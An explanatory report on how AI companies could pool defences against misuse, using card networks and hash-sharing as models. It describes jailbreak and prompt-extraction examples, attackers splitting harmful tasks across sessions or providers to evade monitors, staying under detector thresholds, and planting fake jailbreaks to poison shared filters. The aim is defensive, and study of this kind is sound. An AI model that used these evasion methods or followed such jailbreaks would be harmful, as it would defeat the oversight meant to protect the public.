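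| Reliable reports of loss | For stolen keys, rarely for other misuse | For stolen keys, rarely for other misuse | Depends on reports from customers and providers | Almost none |
| Assigned liability | Possible by contract with customers | Possible by contract with customers and developers | Possible by contract with customers and providers | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Power to expel | From its own service | From every model on the platform | From the routing service only | No, though websites can delete copies |

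#### A common channel

No AI company is in Visa's position, because an attacker can choose among many AI providers or download a model, whereas a thief using a stolen card has to go through a system that the card's issuer accepts. Amazon can see a customer's requests to several developers' models on Bedrock, but not what the same customer does on Google's cloud or in ChatGPT.

Routing services are the closest AI equivalent to a payment network. If a customer uses one to send part of a task to Claude and part to a less protected model, the service's operator may be able to see both parts. This could help defend against attacks that combine models, but attackers who know this can open an account with each provider directly. Visa's customers can't bypass its network so easily, though Visa processed only 258 billion of the 329 billion payments and cash transactions made under its brand in 2025.

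AI providers may not need a shared channel to pool their defences. Visa now also sells its fraud scores for payments on other card networks. AI providers could likewise keep their traffic separate and send a few facts about a suspicious account to a common scoring service. The service would have only the facts that providers sent, so it would be less useful than a shared channel against attackers who look innocent to each company individually.

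#### A standard record

Card payments are easy to compare because each has an amount, a time, a merchant and a card number. Requests to an AI model are harder to compare because they can range from a single sentence to the start of a week of work on thousands of files. Providers could instead agree on standard records for accounts, such as when each account opened, how its owner paid and which safety classifiers its requests set off. They already produce much of this information, though in different forms. Wrappers would also need to attach a safety identifier for each user.

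Conversations are harder to standardize than card payments and much more private. Visa's record shows that Priya spent £60 at a clothes shop. Her conversations with a chatbot might reveal that she is leaving her husband and needs a coat for an interview. Providers therefore have good reasons to share less about each customer than card networks do, and under zero data retention they may not have the conversations to share.

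#### Reports of loss

The biggest difference is probably in how easily payment networks and AI providers learn about harm. A cardholder gets a statement that lists every payment, and has a reason to complain about a false one. Someone who loses money to a scam email doesn't know which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. A hospital might discover a break-in months later and never learn that the attacker had used Claude to find the flaw. AI providers therefore rarely find out whether a request they allowed did any harm.

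A classifier's alerts can't replace these reports, because they only record the classifier's own decisions. A new classifier trained on those decisions would repeat the same mistakes. Investigators can check a sample by hand, but they may still be unable to tell what someone wanted, as in Anthropic's biology cases.

Stolen API keys are an exception. If a thief uses a florist's key to run a hacking campaign, the florist gets the bill, much as Priya gets her card statement. The florist knows nobody at the shop sent those requests, so the provider gets a reliable report and can search whatever logs it has kept. It may learn which other accounts the thief used and how the thief's traffic differed from the florist's. The report could still come late if the florist rarely checks the bill, or if the thief uses too little to be noticed.

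Some account fraud also produces good evidence. If someone pays for an AI subscription with a stolen card, the cardholder will eventually dispute the payment, and the card network will tell the provider's bank. A provider can also catch a reseller relay by buying access from it, sending test requests, and looking for them in the provider's own logs. This evidence doesn't show what users did with the model, but it gives the provider better grounds for closing an account than a suspicious conversation would.

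#### Assigned liability

Card networks mostly divide known losses among companies that have signed contracts. The amount is on the cardholder's statement, and the shop and both banks have agreed to rules for who pays. Much of the harm from AI misuse falls on people who have no contract with any provider, and it can be hard to put a price on. If an attacker used three models to break into a hospital's network, someone would have to decide how much each one contributed.

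AI also has no equivalent of the chip terminal. Providers could agree on simple requirements that an outsider can check, such as attaching user codes, keeping logs for 30 days or replacing leaked keys within a day of a warning. A cloud could then charge a wrapper that didn't meet them for investigating abuse by its users. This charge would cover much less than every victim's losses, but the companies could impose it through their existing contracts, without waiting for courts or new laws.

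The American experience is a reason for some caution. Liability moved quickly to merchants, including some small ones that had bought chip terminals and were still waiting for certification. A small wrapper company could be in the same position if a large cloud provider wrote the rules. It would pay for failures it had few means to prevent, while the provider kept the records needed to contest the charges.

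#### The power to expel

A merchant on the shared list may be unable to take cards from any bank, which can ruin the business. A banned AI customer usually loses access to only one provider. The operator of the virology platform lost access to Claude for only days.

A shared list of expelled AI customers would make it harder for them to move to another provider, but only if providers knew who their customers were. Acquirers list the names of a merchant's owners, whereas an AI provider often has only an email address and a payment method, both of which an attacker can replace. Lists would work better against resellers and wrappers than against individuals, because resellers and wrappers need a name that customers recognize.

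Even if a shared list of expelled customers were perfect, those customers could still use open-weight models, so the severity of the punishment depends on how far those models lag behind the best closed ones.

### Where AI could have a network

The companies that sell access to the strongest closed models have the best chance of building something like a card network. There are few of them, they already have contracts with the main clouds, and attackers can't download their models. They could start with stolen keys, fake accounts and relays, where the evidence is most like that of card fraud. For example, the French-speaking hacktivist who switched between stolen keys would have had more trouble if one key owner's complaint had led to checks on the other owners' traffic.

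Cloud providers and routing services could join because they control accounts and can see requests to more than one developer's models. Hosts of open-weight models could also join, and act when other companies warn them about one of their customers.

An attacker who runs downloaded weights on private computers is outside any network for sharing defences. The network's members might detect the attacker only if they also used a guarded service. Defences that don't depend on the model, such as fixing vulnerable software, would have to deal with attackers who don't use one.

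A network of closed providers would probably also push some attackers towards open models, as chip cards may have pushed some card criminals online. This could still be a good result if the open models were less capable. But Britain's experience is a reason to measure misuse everywhere, because a count limited to face-to-face payments in British shops would have missed the rise in fraud abroad.

### Fingerprints for known files

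Online platforms already share a simpler kind of defence. When a company finds an image of child sexual abuse, it can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and share the hash without sharing the image. Other companies compute hashes of uploaded images and look for matches. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a widely used tool for this, in 2009. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the companies founded, now runs it. Each member decides how to respond to a match.

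An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so these systems use fingerprints that change only slightly when the picture does. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records whether each square is brighter than the one beside it, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the fingerprint has 64 digits, saving the picture at lower quality might change three of them, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. A platform that treats eight or fewer differences as a match would catch the copy and almost never match an unrelated picture. Heavier editing, such as cropping or mirroring, can still defeat a simple fingerprint.

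Sharing fingerprints works without a common channel, assigned liability or the power to expel anyone. The platforms need only a standard record, the fingerprint, and a reliable label from the person who checked the original. For child sexual abuse images, the label remains right wherever the file appears, because the image is illegal for almost anyone to share.

A fingerprint of a prompt's text can miss the same request in different words. For example, "How do I get red wine out of a white carpet?" and "Someone spilled Merlot on our cream rug, what now?" are the same request but share almost no words. Someone rewording a prompt also has more freedom than someone editing a forbidden image, which has to stay recognizable to be worth sharing. The reworded prompt only has to get a useful answer, and another model can write a thousand versions of it.

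A provider could instead compare meanings, by checking how close the prompts' representations are inside a model. This would connect the two carpet questions, but it would also connect many harmless requests with harmful ones. A nurse and a poisoner might ask in exactly the same words how much of a medicine is dangerous, and a provider can't tell from any fingerprint what either means to do with the answer.

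Fingerprints would still catch attackers who copy a known jailbreak unchanged. A shared list of them could have helped providers recognize the two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's April 2025 notice until people started rewording them. Sites that distribute open-weight models could also use fingerprints to block new uploads of a model file they had already removed, but the same model stored at a different precision would be a different file and wouldn't match.

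### When a shared list is wrong

Shared lists can also spread one company's mistakes. Suppose a human rights group posts a video of an air strike and a moderator mistakes it for terrorist propaganda. Once the video's fingerprint is in a shared database, other platforms may remove the video without anyone watching it. If five companies reject it, one moderator's mistake looks to the group like five independent judgements. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticized such arrangements for giving a few companies great influence over what people can post, with little outside oversight.

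The mistakes are hard to find because outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint what picture it came from. They are also more likely with terrorist material than with images of child sexual abuse, since journalists, researchers and prosecutors have legitimate reasons to use the same videos. GIFCT's members can ignore a match, but a small company with few moderators may find it easier to accept the list than to check it.

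A mistaken entry on a list of suspicious AI customers could do more damage than the removal of one video. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a vaccine researcher and her provider bans her. If the provider shares only her name and the word "biology", other companies might ban her too, and each new ban could look like further evidence against her. She would have no equivalent of Priya's card statement to show that the first company was wrong.

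Card networks reduce this problem by listing the reasons a bank must report a merchant, and by letting the other side contest a disputed payment with evidence. An AI list could record which company made each entry, why, and whether a person had reviewed it. Other providers could then treat the entry as a reason to look at the account rather than as proof of misuse. If five entries were based on one original report, providers would also need to count them as one piece of evidence, and to remove all five if the reporting company withdrew it.

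## Signals AI providers could share and what they would catch

A signal is information about an attack or attacker that one provider can pass to another. Some signals describe the attack, such as the text of a jailbreak. They reveal little about users, but they help only against similar attacks. Others identify the attacker, such as a payment card number. These can help a provider find someone whose requests all look innocent, but they are personal data, and attackers can often replace them.

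The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements, since they depend on how hard the attacker tries to stay hidden.

| Signal | What it catches | How soon it goes stale | What it reveals about users | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak examples | The same jailbreak and its variants | When attackers change method | Little, once the provider removes personal details | Invents a new method |
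| Training data for classifiers | A whole kind of jailbreak or harmful request | Slowly | Nothing if a model wrote it, a lot if it contains real conversations | Finds a kind of request the data doesn't cover |
| Account and payment identifiers | The same person or group at another provider | At once for an email address, later for a card | Who they are, and that a company suspects them | Uses new emails, stolen cards or a reseller |
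| Network addresses | Accounts that share a connection | Often within days | Rough location, sometimes an employer | Rents a server elsewhere |
| Patterns of behaviour | Organized groups, even on new accounts | When attackers learn which pattern gives them away | What people use the model for | Spreads the work out or imitates ordinary customers |

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Suppose a bakery's chatbot must keep a bread recipe secret, and someone gets it by asking for a bedtime story in which a grandmother reads the recipe aloud. A filter that blocks this exact request would miss the same trick with a sea captain and a cake recipe. But the bakery can ask a language model to describe the trick and write a thousand more requests that use it. A classifier trained on these, along with ordinary requests for bedtime stories, can learn to recognize the trick.

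Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on six jailbreak methods. They gave the defender one successful example of each and had a Llama model generate 1,000 variants per method. Of the five ways they tested to use the variants, the best was to fine-tune a classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does. Across three main models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of modified attacks, such as those using a different cipher, by 93.6%.

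When the team fine-tuned the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it used all the variants. The classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. Searching prompts for telltale patterns of text worked nearly as well against the original kinds of attack, but much less well against modified ones.

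Someone still has to notice the first successful jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Sharing helps because a company whose model has been jailbroken can warn the others before anyone tries the same jailbreak on their models.

Later systems update filters that are already in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for prompts unlike its usual traffic and learns from them. It reached its best detection rate on new jailbreaks after a median of two training updates. Complex jailbreaks took longer, and the filter often remained worse at detecting them.

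*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a live product from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a small classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language too.

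A provider that shares only attacks, without harmless examples, could lead others to block everything that resembles an attack. Before Sangfor updated its filter for role-play jailbreaks, the filter caught 97% of these jailbreaks but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. After the update, it caught 98% of the jailbreaks and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless requests.

Some threats don't look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary prose, it detected nothing new and so never adapted. Sangfor mostly learns of such gaps from customers. A bank, for example, might notice that the filter lets through requests for help with gambling. Other providers may have the same gap but no customer who complains, so a report from one company could be useful to all of them.

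A provider could share the 30 examples or the finished training data. The finished data saves work, but Sangfor's system selects it using its own current filter, keeping every training example that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about and only some of the others. Filters make different mistakes, so another company would do better to receive the whole batch and make its own selection. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*.

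### Accounts, payments and network addresses

If someone's requests are all harmless, as when a company collects Claude's answers to train its own model, a better filter doesn't help and the provider has to work out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to three Chinese developers. The accounts of one developer, DeepSeek, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also used IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same groups on their own services.

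Each of these clues is weak by itself. A university or mobile operator may put thousands of people behind one network address, so blocking it would lock out many bystanders. The address may also belong to someone else the next day, so a provider that shares it needs to say when the suspicious activity took place. The recipient should look for a second clue before acting.

A payment card is harder to replace than an email address, but a reseller relay's card doesn't identify the relay's customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

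Technology companies have more experience of sharing account details to fight child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a programme with 31 member companies, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but most were web links or file fingerprints, and only 6,941 were account details. The coalition now wants members to share newer signals, because old ones often concern activity that other companies have already dealt with. It also wants several identifiers for each offender, so that one is more likely to match.

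Identifiers can help even after an attacker has returned under another name. In one Lantern case, details from Meta led the games company Roblox to other accounts linked to a user it had banned. In another, Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, found 18 accounts connected to suspected sales of abuse material. But many signals may not lead to anything useful. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports that companies in a pilot shared 1,935 signals, which helped financial firms open 108 investigations. One investigation can draw on several signals, so the ratio isn't a success rate.

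### Patterns of behaviour

An attacker can replace an account in minutes, but may find it harder to change what they use it for. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It could describe that pattern to another provider without naming any customers.

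The obvious signals, technical skill and the number of hacking techniques used, may be poor guides to who is dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking from 0 to 100 for risk, and both signals were only weakly correlated with the score (0.28 and 0.27). The best marker of a high score was using the model to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

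But all 832 accounts were malicious, so the study can't show how often honest customers behave the same way. A security tester hired to break into a company's network also moves from one computer to the next. A provider that received this pattern as a signal would need to know whether the customer had permission.

Raising the alarm at the right moment is also hard. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups, partly on conversations in which a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. The best set-ups were good at telling these conversations from innocent ones, but all of them were poor at raising the first alarm between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the task, typically a gap of about ten messages. A late alarm doesn't stop that attack, though it could still warn other companies about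 the attacker.

### Adding up separate sessions

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much attackers gain by putting each step of a task in a new conversation. It tested nine models, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on two harmful tasks: assembling a phishing kit, which steals passwords with a fake login page, and making a petrol bomb. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the attacker put all the steps in one prompt, 26% when the steps were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. Dividing the work made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

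Their detector, Magnet, ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component 1 if the output contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Magnet then combines a user's sessions with a bitwise OR, which gives 1 wherever any session has a 1:

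*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

Suppose an attack has four components, and each session is recorded as four digits that show which components appeared in it. A user's first session gives 1000, the second 0000, the third 0100 and the fourth 1000 again. The combined record is 1100, which is two of the four components. Magnet flags the user when the total reaches a chosen fraction. Repeating a component doesn't raise the total. Innocent sessions don't lower it, so an attacker can't use them to hide the components.

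Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases. One judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together. Isak and Dressman don't report false-alarm rates, but the rates in the table follow from their other figures if half the cases were harmless.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were right | Implied false-alarm rate |
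|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 44.6% | 96.2% | About 1.8% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | About 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% | About 3.6% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps. Magnet's lead of three percentage points over the detector that used 20 messages is less certain, because it amounts to only about five attacks in a test this size. Magnet held up better when the attacker repeated one session's messages 25 times. The copies displaced other evidence from the 20 messages, and that detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

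Magnet can find only attacks whose components an expert has already listed, and the study covers two kinds of harm. Magnet also assumes that the attacker uses one user ID throughout. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment methods, device details or network addresses could link several accounts, but they haven't tested this.

### When the sessions are at different companies

Suppose Magnet flags anyone who has obtained three of the four components. A user gets the first and second from one company, which records 1100, and the second and fourth from another, which records 0101. Neither company flags the user, but their combined record, 1101, shows three components, so Magnet would flag the user if the companies shared their records.

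To combine their records, the companies would need the same list of components and a way to tell that both records belong to one person. They would also have to exchange records of people they don't yet suspect, because this user wouldn't be among the accounts either company had already flagged. But a web designer who built a login page for one client and wrote customer emails for another might have the same record as the attacker. The records reveal much less than the conversations would, but most of them would belong to innocent people.

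Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one family of models, and they expect attackers who combine families to succeed more often.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 900 attackers and 9,999 innocent users. The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is

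900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%.

Banning every flagged account would harm about 11 innocent customers for each attacker. With Magnet's catch rate and implied false-alarm rate, only about one flag in 480 would be correct. Real traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because some of the harmless cases in Magnet's test were failed attacks. Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations when they compare monitors. That rate is reasonable for ranking monitors but too high for a provider to ban people on.

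Now suppose a second provider has the same 10 million users and an equally good detector that makes its mistakes independently. Both providers flag 90% of 90% of the attackers, or 810. They both flag only 0.1% of 0.1% of the innocent users, which is about 10 people. The share of malicious accounts among those flagged twice is

810 / (810 + 10) ≈ 99%.

The two providers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so this is probably a weaker reason to share lists than it looks. A vaccine researcher who asks both companies about the same virus may set off both detectors for the same reason. The table shows how the result changes with the chance that the second provider also flags an innocent user whom the first has flagged.

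| Chance of the same mistake | Innocent users flagged twice | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 14% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. These general tests did not measure how well models spot misuse, but detectors built on similar models could also share mistakes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites older research that found combining classifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. An attacker who exploits a weakness shared by all the detectors can get past all of them.

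Attackers can also use a different identity at each provider. If only one in ten keeps the same identity, the providers can match 81 attackers instead of 810. If the providers' mistakes are independent, 89% of the matches would still be malicious, so the list would look reliable even though it missed more than nine in ten attackers.

If there is also a 10% chance of the same mistake, the list contains 81 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Attackers make up only 7% of the matches, slightly less than on one provider's own list. Honest users are easier to match because they have no reason to hide, which lowers that share further.

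A second flag on a customer is more informative when it is based on different evidence from the first. If one provider's classifier flags a customer's questions and another provider has received a cardholder's complaint about the same customer's payment, a single misunderstanding is unlikely to explain both.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two companies may want to know which suspicious customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Replacing each email address with a hash doesn't keep the lists private, because either company could hash millions of known addresses and see which ones appear on the other's list.

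Private set intersection solves this by having each company scramble the entries with its own secret number. In a simplified example, a public rule turns an email address into the number 4. Company A's secret is 3 and company B's is 5. After every calculation, they divide the result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

1. A raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, and sends B the remainder, 18. B raises 18 to the power 5 and gets a remainder of 3.
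2. B raises 4 to the power 5, which gives 1,024, and sends A the remainder, 12. A raises 12 to the power 3 and also gets a remainder of 3.

The results match because (4³)⁵ equals (4⁵)³, so the order of the scrambling doesn't matter. An address that became 9 would end up as 6 and wouldn't match. If B returns A's scrambled entries in their original order but shuffles its own list, A learns only which of its customers are on both lists and how long B's list is. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can work backwards to the secrets.

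Related methods can also combine information attached to the matching entries. Two companies could use them to add up their Magnet records and reveal only the users whose total passed the threshold. This would take more computing, but it would deal with much of the privacy problem of exchanging records about people nobody suspects.

Private matching doesn't make the lists correct. If both companies have wrongly flagged the vaccine researcher, it finds her just as reliably as it would find an attacker. It also misses an attacker who gave the companies different email addresses. A dishonest member could add a journalist's address to its own list to find out whether the other company suspects her. The companies would need to check what members add to their lists and limit how often members can compare them.

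Lantern instead lets approved members see its signals, which helps investigators understand a case but requires more trust in every member.

### How sharing can fail

Before Lantern launched, the consultancy BSR assessed its effects on human rights. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* found that signals lose context when they pass between platforms, which makes wrongful blocking more likely. It also found that the harm can accumulate when several companies act on the same signal. Someone locked out of every AI service may lose a tool they need for work.

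That person may also struggle to find out what happened. BSR warns that companies may penalize users without notice for something they did on another platform. Users may get no explanation or way to appeal, and companies may be slow to delete incorrect signals. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If a second company banned a user because of a mistaken signal, the user would need the first company to correct the mistake and then the second to lift the ban.

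Lantern's rules reduce these risks. Staff must review a signal before they upload it, and the recipient must find a violation of its own rules before it acts. These checks are slower than an automatic ban, and the second would be hard for an AI provider that has kept no conversations.

Someone could also plant false reports. A dishonest reseller might report a competitor's customers as attackers, or send a provider fake jailbreaks that resemble ordinary questions about vaccines. Rapid response would make the fake jailbreaks more harmful, because the system might turn one example into a thousand and train the filter to block them all. Testing the filter on ordinary conversations would show whether it wrongly blocks questions on many subjects, but could miss the problem on a rare one. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat, partly to make their system harder to poison. Recording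 the source of each example would also help, because members could then remove every variant made from a fake.

Details of shared defences can leak to attackers. BSR notes that openness about a programme like Lantern may help malicious users understand it. An attacker who obtained Magnet's list of components could stop just short of the threshold on each account. A classifier's training data could be even more useful, because the attacker could train a copy of the filter and test attacks on it privately. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may design jailbreaks to exploit it.

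Providers can limit what a leak would reveal. Rapid response relies on learning the jailbreak technique, so a provider could often replace the dangerous request with a milder one before sharing the jailbreak. Recipients would still get a working jailbreak, so companies would probably want to fix their own services before sharing it, but it may keep working elsewhere while they wait.

Banned attackers can also return faster than companies share information about them, as the virology platform's operator did within days. MiniMax adapted just as quickly while it was collecting Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A list of account names updated weekly would do little against a group like this. Payment details and patterns of behaviour would stay useful for longer, and a filter trained on the group's jailbreaks would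 work on its new accounts from the first request.

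## Who shares information today, and what holds sharing back

Six large AI companies have agreed to warn each other about some attacks. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the agreement in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum.

The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. "Threats" are attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorized access to it, and a warning might describe the attacker or the method. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. A company could therefore warn the others, before any misuse occurred, that its newest model was unexpectedly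 good at this.

The Forum's information sharing concentrates on dangers to national security and public safety, including biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced hacking threats. A jailbreak that only produces convincing scam emails would probably fall outside its scope. The rules also limit what a company may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing a model or improving a filter, and all of them concern safety or security. If Meta learned that a rival's model was easy to jailbreak, it could check its own models for the same weakness but couldn't tell its sales team.

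Outsiders can't easily judge how much the agreement has achieved. The Frontier Model Forum reports that members have used it to exchange vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and to develop test data for biology and hacking questions that could serve good or harmful ends. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't publish how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they did so, or how often a warning helped a recipient stop an attack. Lantern, the child-safety programme, publishes yearly counts of its signals by type. If the Forum published similar figures, attackers would learn very little, and outsiders could see how many jailbreaks members exchange each year.

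Some of the companies also began cooperating against unauthorized distillation in 2026. Fake accounts that collect a model's answers seem to fit the Forum's definition of a threat, because they give a competitor access it isn't supposed to have. But the companies have a commercial interest as well as a safety interest in stopping copies, so outsiders have more reason to ask what they exchange about distillation than about a jailbreak for nerve gas.

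### Who is missing

Three of the Forum's members belong to companies that run the largest clouds. If a warning reaches those companies' cloud businesses, it could protect customers who use models from many developers. SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Hugging Face, the routing service OpenRouter, and hosts such as Together AI and Groq are not members either. The deployers an attacker is most likely to try second therefore don't get the warnings.

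The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of highly capable models. That could include SpaceX, but a company that only hosts other people's models might have to wait. Reseller relays will presumably never join, since many make money by breaking the members' terms.

Some of the missing companies have formed their own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July with founders including Hugging Face, Databricks, Cloudflare and IBM (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). It aims to build and share open security tools that defenders can run and control themselves. A small host could use such a tool to screen requests, but would still need to hear about the newest jailbreak from someone else.

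### Reporting one jailbreak to five companies

Suppose Leila, an independent researcher, finds a jailbreak that gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to explain how to make a chemical weapon. She wants all five companies to fix the problem before anyone else finds it. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, examined what someone in her position could do.

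| Company | Where Leila can report it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty programme, if it accepts her | She can't disclose the jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI | Bounty programme, if it accepts her | She must keep every prompt, answer and finding confidential |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Neither lets her describe the method or promises any action |
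| SpaceXAI | A general safety email address | She may get only an automated reply |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Its programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks |

If Leila reports to OpenAI first and signs its confidentiality agreement, it isn't clear whether she may then tell Google about the same jailbreak. The agreement could therefore delay the repair of four other models. She might also worry about reporting at all, since testing a model for forbidden answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and their promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

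The entry for SpaceXAI is based on Barton-Cooper's experience. In October 2025, he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak and included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only the automated reply.

Leila would have had an easier time with a hacking jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report these through Anthropic's unpaid programme without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened this channel because of the government's shutdown of Fable 5. Their reason is that jailbreaks for chemical weapons are at least as dangerous but still go through the closed programme. The hacking programme shows that a company can accept jailbreak reports without requiring confidentiality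 agreements.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a defender can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, because a model's underlying weakness may take years to remove, while a filter can be updated quickly. Sangfor, the Chinese security company, updates its filter for a new attack within a day. Google would still need Leila's report to make the quick fix, even if the long-term one took years.

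### Reasons for secrecy

The companies have a good reason for some secrecy. If Leila posted her jailbreak on social media, anyone could use it until the companies blocked it. Security researchers have traditionally given a software maker a few months to repair a flaw before they publish it. Meanwhile, the researchers can still warn other affected companies in private.

An indefinite ban on disclosure is harder to justify, but keeping some details secret after the first company's fix may be justified. Leila's jailbreak may still work on four other companies' models. If one of those models has public weights, some copies will never be fixed. A set deadline for publishing the full prompt could therefore help attackers more than it would for ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the agreement keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their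 work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. It would also let them notify governments and other affected developers.

Companies also keep jailbreaks secret to protect their reputations. They like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. They grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules the person reporting can't see. One company may treat Leila's jailbreak as an emergency while another treats it as a minor complaint, and she would have no way to appeal. Anthropic's draft severity scale could reduce these differences for hacking, but it doesn't cover chemical weapons.

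People who can't report a jailbreak on acceptable terms may share it in more harmful ways. Some finders publish on social media, and a dishonest one could sell to criminals. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality terms, and one who worked in the area wrote that signing was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many skilled testers such terms deter, but losing even one could leave a serious jailbreak unfixed for longer.

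### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Leila's task would be simpler if she could send one report to an organization that passed it to everyone affected. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for software flaws since 1988. When someone reports a flaw, the center contacts the makers of the affected products and gives them time to prepare repairs. It then publishes a notice, even if a company has refused to answer.

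The center handled the two jailbreaks in its April 2025 notice this way. It could publish without the companies' cooperation, but it couldn't make them explain what they had fixed.

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's process. It is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would go further. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak by a common standard with outside specialists' help, and notify the affected developers and government bodies at the same time. After the deadline, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty from a fund the developers supply.

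The organization would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each developer took to fix them. This might be the most useful part, because a company now suffers no consequence for ignoring an email reporting a jailbreak. With published figures, customers could see that it took 90 days to make a fix its competitors made in five. Because the developers would be funding the organization that grades them, someone else would need to choose its leaders.

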